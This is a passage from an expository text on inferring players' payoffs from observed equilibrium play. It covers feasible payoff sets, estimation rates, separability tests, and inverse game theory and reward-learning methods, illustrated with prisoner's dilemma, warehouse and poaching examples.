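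Because of this freedom, choices in a prisoner's dilemma also fit a game of pure conflict. We can halve each player's payoffs when the other cooperates, and then shift the payoffs so that a player facing a cooperator gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, while a player facing a defector gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The two players' payoffs then add up to zero at every profile.

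Mixed strategies restrict rescaling, because a player whose opponent randomises has to compare the gain if the opponent takes one action with the loss if the opponent takes another. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, shows that among transformations that act separately on each player and strategy, only positive affine ones preserve the equilibria of every game. These multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add constants. The multiplier can differ between players, so an observer can't tell whether one player's gain is larger than another's loss. Adding up payoffs to measure total welfare therefore requires information from outside the game.

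If payoffs were constant, every profile would be an equilibrium. Requiring strict preferences rules out this case but still allows payoffs that are almost constant, so the data can't show how much the players care about the outcome.

On the membership reading, if two drivers always keep left, keeping right may also be an equilibrium, and their choices don't show whether they would prefer it. Observing both equilibria wouldn't show which one they prefer either. Candogan and colleagues discuss the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to meet but disagree about whether to do O or F. Each gets 0 if they go to different places. The first gets 3 if they meet at O and 2 if they meet at F, while the second gets 2 at O and 3 at F. If we subtract 2 from the first player's payoff whenever the second goes to O, the equilibria stay the same, but the first player gets only 1 from meeting at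 O, so both players now prefer to meet at F.

### The feasible payoff set

Instead of picking one explanation, an analyst can describe all of them. The feasible payoff set contains all payoff functions under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. Suppose the first player chooses U with probability p and the second chooses L with probability q. Write a_UL for the first player's payoff at (U, L), and so on. The first player's average gain from U over D is

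G = q(a_UL − a_DL) + (1 − q)(a_UR − a_DR).

Neither U nor D may earn more than the mixture the player uses. These two requirements become

(1 − p)G ≤ 0 and pG ≥ 0.

If the player always chooses U, then p = 1 and G only has to be at least zero. If the player uses both actions, the inequalities together require G = 0. With b for the second player's payoffs, the corresponding gain from L over R is

H = p(b_UL − b_UR) + (1 − p)(b_DL − b_DR),

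and the requirements are (1 − q)H ≤ 0 and qH ≥ 0. The observer knows p and q, so all four inequalities are linear in the payoffs.

For example, let p = 0.5 and q = 0.25. Then G = 0 means that

a_UL − a_DL = 3(a_DR − a_UR).

If the first player prefers U against L, they must prefer D against R, but only one third as strongly. They could also prefer D against L and U against R, in the same ratio. The second player's frequencies therefore determine the ratio between the first player's payoff differences, but not the sign or size of either difference. Each player has four unknown payoffs and one equation, which leaves three free dimensions per player and six in total.

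### Estimating the set from observed actions

An observer usually sees the players' actions, not the probabilities with which they choose them. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) ask how many observations it takes to estimate the feasible payoff set. Two players, each with n actions, play the same mixed equilibrium in every round, and the observer sees one independently drawn pair of actions per round. All payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate must be accurate to within ε, meaning that for any payoffs in the true set, the estimated set contains payoffs within ε of them in every entry, and vice versa.

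One simple method calculates how often each player took each action and then finds all payoffs for which these frequencies would be an equilibrium. It can go wrong when an action is rare. Suppose the second player always chooses L. If the first player always chooses D, their payoffs need only satisfy a_DL ≥ a_UL, so a_DL = 1 and a_UL = −1 would fit. If the first player instead chooses U with probability 1/1000, they must be indifferent, so a_DL must equal a_UL. Any payoffs that fit then differ from 1 and −1 by at least one unit in at least one entry. But there is a 37% chance that U never appears in a thousand rounds, in which case the method would accept 1 and −1.

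Because an action can be arbitrarily rare, no finite number of observations is enough in general. Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that players choose every action they use with at least some probability π. The number of observations required is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The first term is the number of observations needed to see every action the players use. The second is the number needed to estimate the frequencies, and it quadruples when the permitted error halves. Barbara and colleagues prove that their method achieves this rate and that no other method can do better in the worst case.

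The problem changes if the players are only close to equilibrium, so that neither can gain more than α on average by switching. No minimum probability is then necessary. If α is 0.01 and a player takes an action once in a thousand rounds, that action could cost them the maximum of 2 each time and still reduce their average payoff by only 0.002. It hardly matters whether the observer has seen it. The required number of observations is now of the order

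(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α),

provided that ε is small compared with 1/√n. The hardest cases involve actions that a player takes with a probability of about α/2, because a cost of 2 then uses up the whole tolerance. A slight change in the frequency alters which payoffs fit, and an observer needs many rounds to measure such a rare event precisely. Halving α doubles the number of observations, and the number grows without limit as play approaches exact equilibrium.

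If the observer knows that the game is zero-sum, the rates stay the same but the set is smaller. In a zero-sum game, adding a function of the second player's action to the first player's payoff means subtracting it from the second player's, which changes what the second player wants to do. Without such an assumption, more observations make the estimate of the set more accurate but don't make the set smaller. If two players always defect, the set contains both the original and the altered prisoner's dilemma (with payoffs divided by 5 to fit the range), however long the observer watches.

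### Seeing players respond to different opponents

Observing one equilibrium may not be enough to predict how a player will respond if an opponent's strategy changes. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds with logit errors. One application is a ranger who plans patrols against poachers. Suppose the ranger patrols a site half the time. Poachers who value the site at 2 whether or not there is a patrol behave the same as poachers who value it at 4 without a patrol and 0 with one, because the site's average value is 2 for both groups. If the ranger patrols the site 90% of the time, the average stays at 2 for the first group but falls to 0.4 for the second.

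Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method can guarantee the leader a nearly optimal strategy using the follower's responses to only one leader strategy, even with unlimited observations. They therefore let the leader choose strategies that reveal the most about the follower. After K interactions, the leader's expected loss from imperfect knowledge falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K, the fastest rate possible. They assume that the follower's payoff is a weighted sum of known features and that the leader knows how error-prone the follower is.

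Varying the patrols still doesn't reveal how much the poachers dislike patrols in general. If a patrol harms them equally whichever site they visit, that harm depends only on the ranger's action and doesn't affect their choice of site. The ranger can ignore it when predicting their response, but it matters for measuring how much the patrols harm them.

Choices can reveal such a cost if today's action influences what the others do later. An airline that would rather have a route to itself might fly it at a loss for a few months to keep a competitor away. The loss it accepts then shows how much it cares about the competitor's decision. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out how much an analyst must observe to measure this. If there are M possible states of the market and B combinations of rivals' actions, and payoffs may depend on these in any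 way, the analyst needs at least

(MB − 1) / (M − 1)

different rival strategies, rounded up to a whole number. The analyst also needs two different environments in which actions affect future states differently. With two states and two rival actions, this makes three strategies and two environments. These can be enough to determine the payoffs up to one constant, if the analyst knows how the firm discounts future profits and how its random shocks are distributed. The constant leaves the firm's absolute level of profit unknown.

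Strategies that barely differ satisfy this count but provide little information. A rival that enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three environments has used three strategies. On 241 US airline routes served by both American and Southwest, Liu and Lin found Southwest active in 95.4% of the quarterly observations, so the data provide little information about what happens when it is absent. Even for the rival-dependent payoff difference that is measured best, the range of plausible values is about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to the same width would take about 35 times as much information.

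### Testing whether each opponent's influence is separate

Although choices don't determine payoffs, they can rule out some forms of payoff. Models of networks, for instance of friends who influence each other's effort at school, usually assume that a player's payoff is a sum with one term for each opponent:

uᵢ(s) = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(s_i, s_j).

Root and Sadler give an exact test of whether some payoff of this form fits a player's ranking of their own actions. To apply it, the observer must know this ranking for every combination of the other players' actions. Choices from lines can reveal the ranking.

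Suppose someone wants to attend a meeting if both of two colleagues attend or neither does, but not if only one attends. If each colleague had a separate influence, the gain from attending would be a sum of two numbers, each depending on whether one of the colleagues attends. The gains when both attend and when neither does would then add up to the same total as the gains in the two cases where only one attends. But the first total has to be positive and the second negative, so no payoff of this form fits these preferences.

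The general test is to check for contradictions of this kind, which Root and Sadler call balanced sequences. A balanced sequence is a list of pairs of profiles that differ only in the player's own action. The player likes the first profile in each pair at least as much as the second, and strictly prefers it in at least one pair. For every opponent, each combination of the player's action and that opponent's action appears equally often among the first profiles and the second profiles. A separable payoff would therefore give both groups the same total, but the player's preferences require a higher total for the first group. Root and Sadler prove that, with finitely many actions, a separable payoff fits the player's preferences exactly when there is no balanced sequence.

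The meeting example has a balanced sequence of four pairs. Under further conditions, including a continuous range of actions and at least three sufficiently influential opponents, the observer needs to check only sequences of four. No single length is enough for every finite game. Root and Sadler show that, for any length, some game has preferences that are not separable but have no balanced sequence up to that length. They also prove that the shortest balanced sequence in a game with m profiles has at most (m − 1)^((m+1)/2) pairs, which is about 6,350 for three players with two actions each. Similarly, no fixed length of cycle is enough to check the strong axiom. An analyst can avoid listing sequences by using a linear program to determine whether any terms gᵢⱼ satisfy the required finite set of linear inequalities.

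Passing this test reveals something about a player's incentives, but not about how the others' actions affect their welfare. In a simplified version of one of Root and Sadler's examples, a player chooses effort s when their friends' efforts add up to X. The player's payoff could be s ln X − s², which isn't separable, or −eˢ − Xe⁻ˢ, which is. Both payoffs rank every pair of effort levels the same way, and both make ½ ln X the best choice. When X rises from 4 to 9 and the player adjusts their effort, the first payoff rises from about 0.5 to 1.2, while the second falls from −4 to −6. A programme that made the friends work harder would therefore benefit a player with the first payoff and harm one with the second, even though both players would choose the same effort.

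## How do methods for inferring rewards choose among the objectives that fit?

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want to predict what other players will do next. In inverse game theory, they assume that the players are in equilibrium and look for payoffs that would make the players' choices an equilibrium. When the players' actions also affect the situation they face next, computer scientists call the task multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning and the payoffs rewards.

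A test of equilibrium checks whether any payoffs would make the observed choices an equilibrium, whereas methods for inferring rewards assume equilibrium and use it to infer the payoffs. If the players were not in equilibrium, a test may detect this, but most inference methods still return the payoffs that come closest to fitting, so the quality of the fit has to be checked separately. The feasible payoff set usually contains many payoff functions, so every method needs a further assumption to choose among them.

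### Two early approaches

In 2011 Kevin Waugh, Brian Ziebart and Andrew Bagnell studied this problem for correlated equilibrium, in which players receive private recommendations that may depend on each other, and nobody gains by ignoring their own. Traffic lights are an example, because a driver who sees green expects the crossing traffic to see red. Waugh and colleagues assumed that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and tolls. They narrowed down the possible behaviour by limiting regret, the amount a player could have gained by acting differently. They then picked the most random behaviour that remained, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Liao, Zhu and colleagues note in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) that this work aimed mainly to predict behaviour, not to recover payoffs.

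In 2015, Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers studied games whose payoffs can be described with relatively few numbers. For example, if 20 drivers each choose between two roads, there are over a million strategy profiles, but if a driver's delay depends only on how many others take the same road, 40 numbers describe all the delays. They showed how to find payoffs for such games in polynomial time when the observed behaviour is a correlated equilibrium. Once the behaviour is known, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the unknown numbers, as they were for the feasible payoff set.

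### Minimising the gain from deviating

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, extend this work to Nash equilibrium and to games with continuous actions. They describe the search as a contest between two imaginary players. One picks θ, the unknown parameters of the payoff functions. The other picks a deviation yᵢ for each real player i and tries to make the total gain from these deviations as large as possible, while the first tries to make it as small as possible:

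min over θ, max over y, of Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, s_-i; θ) − uᵢ(s; θ)],

where s is the observed profile. The maximum is never below zero, because the second player can leave every action as it is. It equals zero exactly when s is a Nash equilibrium under θ.

For example, suppose two players choose (D, R) in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with euro payments. Both earn €7, but either could earn €8 by switching, which would leave the other with €3. Assume each player's payoff is their own earnings plus θ times the other's, with θ between 0 and 1. Switching then changes a player's payoff by 1 − 4θ, so (D, R) is an equilibrium if θ is at least 1/4.

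The algorithm adjusts θ and the deviations in small steps. If it starts at θ = 0.8 with no deviations, it stays there because nobody can gain. If it starts at θ = 0, it has to move up to about 1/4 or higher. The starting point therefore influences which of the suitable values it returns.

The result also depends on the assumed form of the payoffs. Healy found subjects who seemed to like the act of cooperating itself. If these players had the same motive, the algorithm would still return a θ of at least 1/4. An analyst who trusted this value would expect them to give up €1 whenever doing so earned someone else €5, which they might not do.

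Goktas and colleagues prove that the search is fast if each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy and smooth, and the gain from any deviation is convex in θ. The number of steps needed to bring the total gain below ε then grows no faster than 1/ε². The example meets these conditions when we allow mixed strategies. Computing an equilibrium from known payoffs can be much harder, but here the equilibrium is given.

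For games that unfold over time, the algorithm estimates payoffs by simulating play. The proven bound is still polynomial, but it grows like 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about a thousand. Often the observer sees only samples of play, or totals such as market demand. The algorithm must then also find equilibrium strategies that reproduce the data on average, and it is only guaranteed to reach a point where small changes no longer improve the fit, which may not be the best fit.

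Goktas and colleagues tried the basic method on 500 simulated games of each of several types. Three of the types are markets in which buyers with limited budgets purchase several goods. In linear markets, buyers add up the values of the goods. In Leontief markets, they need goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In Cobb–Douglas markets, they spend a fixed share of their budget on each good.

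| Market | Unknown parameters | True parameters recovered | Average gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Linear | Budgets and preferences | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Leontief | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Leontief | Budgets and preferences | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Cobb–Douglas | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
| Cobb–Douglas | Budgets and preferences | 99.6% | 0.0004 |

In linear markets with unknown budgets and preferences, the inferred parameters left players little to gain from deviating, but they matched the true parameters only 12% of the time. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the inferred objectives are correct. The method recovered the true parameters more often in two models of competing firms, in 95.2% of games when firms chose quantities and 78% when they chose prices.

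Goktas and colleagues also modelled the Spanish electricity market as a game between resellers, who set prices, and consumers, who choose how much to buy today and tomorrow. The model's price forecasts had half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. As they describe the experiment, though, the training and test periods overlap by a year, because the training data run to December 2018 and the test period begins in January 2018. Nobody knows the true payoffs in this market, so the forecasts can't confirm the inferred payoffs.

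### Turning choice frequencies into equations

Under quantal response, unlike in an exact mixed equilibrium, how often a player takes each action shows how much better one action is than another. For the logit form described earlier, taking logarithms gives

ūᵢⱼ − ūᵢₖ = (1/λ) ln(pᵢⱼ / pᵢₖ).

If λ is 0.5 and a player takes one action 60% of the time and another 40%, the first must earn 0.81 more on average than the second. Computer scientists call this model entropy regularisation, because a player who maximises their expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of their choices behaves the same way.

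Liao and colleagues use these equations to infer payoffs in two-player zero-sum games, with a method they first presented in 2025. They assume that λ is known. Suppose a thief chooses between warehouses A and B while a guard protects one of them. The thief gains α at A or β at B if the guard is elsewhere, and nothing otherwise, and the guard loses whatever the thief gains. The thief goes to each warehouse half the time, the guard protects A 60% of the time, and λ is 1. The thief's choices give the first equation and the guard's give the second:

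0.4α − 0.6β = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0

0.5α − 0.5β = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The only solution is α ≈ 2.43 and β ≈ 1.62. In an exact mixed Nash equilibrium, the players would be indifferent, so both right-hand sides would be zero and the only payoffs that fit would be α = β = 0.

Larger games have too many unknowns. With four actions for one player and six for the other, there are 24 payoffs but only eight equations. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are weighted sums of d known features. They prove that the weights are unique exactly when the equations have rank d, meaning that d of them are independent.

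In the warehouse example, suppose the thief also gains an unknown amount γ at a guarded warehouse. The two equations then have three unknowns, and adding the same number to α, β and γ changes nobody's choices. In such cases, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of weights that fit, up to a chosen maximum size. For a single answer, they suggest the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that solution is α ≈ 1.08, β ≈ 0.27 and γ ≈ −1.35, so the thief would appear to suffer a loss at a guarded warehouse, although γ = 0 fits the data equally well.

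If the weights are unique, the error in the estimated payoffs falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. If both players have twice as many actions, the observer needs about four times as many observations to keep the total error the same. The payoffs of rare actions are especially hard to estimate because the equations use logarithms. If λ is 1 and an action appears twice in a thousand plays instead of once, its estimated payoff rises by 0.69. If the action never appears, its equation has no finite solution.

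Simulations with 1,000 to 1,000,000 observations agreed with this rate when the weights were unique. When they weren't, the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the play they predicted did. Something similar happened in a game with four states and six time steps, where the method first estimates the long-run value of each action and then subtracts the expected value of what follows to obtain the immediate reward:

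| Observations | Error in rewards | Error in predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, the error in predicted play fell by 66%, but the error in the rewards fell by only 41%.

The method can infer the wrong rewards if the game is not zero-sum. Suppose stolen goods are worth half as much to the thief as to the guard. The players in the example would choose as before, because the thief's equation still holds when α and β are halved. The method would then estimate the thief's gains at twice their true value.

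The assumed form of the errors matters too, particularly when a player strongly favors one action. Under the uniform errors in Gui and Taşkesen's example, a player who takes the better of two actions 60% of the time gains €0.80 more from it than from the other, almost the same as with logit errors and λ = 0.5. But if the player takes it 90% of the time, the difference is €3.20 with uniform errors and about €4.40 with logit errors. An analyst could partly check these assumptions when there are more equations than unknown weights, since one set of weights should satisfy them all. Least squares, which Liao and colleagues use, returns the closest-fitting weights even if no set satisfies every equation.

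### Estimating rationality as well

An observer rarely knows λ. In the warehouse example, if λ were 0.5 instead of 1, the same choices would give α ≈ 4.87 and β ≈ 3.24. The observer can't tell from the choices alone whether people chose carefully with little at stake or carelessly with more at stake.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, build on the method of Liao and colleagues to estimate the payoffs and the players' rationality together. They write τ for 1/λ, so a higher τ means more random choices. The estimate takes three steps:

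1. Solve the equations by least squares as if τ were 1. This gives the feature weights divided by the true τ.
2. Assume a length for the true list of weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The usual assumption is 1.
3. Choose τ so that multiplying the weights from step 1 by it gives that length.

The answer is unique if the equations have rank d and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. But we can't infer how rational the players are (λ) from their choices alone. Virk and colleagues replace an assumption about λ with one about the size of the payoffs.

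They compared their method with the earlier one in simulated games where each player had ten actions and the payoffs depended on five features. The true τ was 2, the true weights had length 1, and each estimate used 10,000 observations:

| Method | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| τ estimated, length of weights known | 0.12 |
| τ correctly assumed to be 2 | 0.14 |
| τ wrongly assumed to be 1 | 0.50 |
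| τ wrongly assumed to be 4 | 1.04 |

The large errors follow from the scale ambiguity. Assuming half the true τ halves all the weights, which moves a weight vector of length 1 by 0.5, and assuming twice the true τ doubles them, which moves it by 1. The new method's error was similar to that of the method given the true τ, but the new method was given the true length of the weight vector instead.

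If the assumed length is wrong, τ is wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights don't change. An observer can still learn that the thief values warehouse A one and a half times as much as B. Virk and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the assumed length ranged from a tenth to ten times the true length.

They also tried leaving out one of the five features. The error in predicted play still fell with more data and remained fairly small. The estimated weights also moved closer to the best approximation possible with the remaining four features. More data therefore can't show what the players thought of the missing feature.

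### Recovering only what a decision requires

In the games between a leader and a follower described earlier, Bergerault and colleagues seek an estimate of the follower's reward that is good enough for the leader, such as the ranger, to choose a strategy, even if it isn't the true reward. They measure the error by how much worse the leader does against the real follower when using the strategy that would be best if the estimate were correct, compared with the best possible strategy. Two rewards that always produce the same responses from the follower are equally good by this measure.

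This aim makes the scale ambiguity less important, because the follower's responses depend only on λ multiplied by the payoffs. If the leader uses a λ twice the true value, the estimated payoffs will be half their true size, and the two errors will cancel in every prediction. The errors no longer cancel if the follower becomes more or less careful.

As the earlier patrol example showed, responses to a single leader strategy may not reveal enough even for this aim. One of Bergerault and colleagues' test games shows how this can lower the leader's payoff. The leader earns 0.75 from every action except the first, which earns 1 if the follower chooses option 2 and nothing otherwise. Option 2 is worth 1 more to the follower than option 1 when the leader takes the first action, and otherwise the follower is indifferent. With λ = 2, the follower would choose option 2 about 88% of the time in response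 to the first action, so the leader would earn 0.88 on average.

A leader who never tries the first action sees the follower choose each option half the time, no matter how long the leader watches. A follower who is always indifferent could make the same choices, and against that follower the first action would earn only 0.5, so the leader can't tell whether to switch. In this game, the leader could find out by trying the first action. In general, if the follower has n actions, observing responses to one leader strategy gives at most n − 1 equations, which can determine at most n − 1 weights.

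After each response, Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm finds the reward weights that make all the responses so far most likely. It then picks the next strategy based on how much the response should reduce the remaining uncertainty. The theoretical guarantee requires an initial exploration phase that can be exponentially long when the follower responds strongly to payoffs, but this phase made little difference in their main simulation.

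That simulation models elephant poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using recorded elephant movements. The ranger chooses among 23 patrol schedules and the poacher among 23 sites. The new algorithm did about as well as the alternatives or better, even though some of them learned from a leader who already played an optimal or equilibrium strategy. One alternative, based on the method of Liao and colleagues, also received twice as many observations. The new algorithm's advantage was clearest when the researchers used the estimated rewards to plan patrols for ten other sets of priorities without collecting more data.

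The simulated poachers met the algorithm's assumptions, but real poachers may avoid a site for reasons nobody has recorded. They may also realise that the ranger is learning from them and visit poor sites at first to draw patrols away from better ones. The ranger would then mistake those visits for a preference and protect the wrong places.
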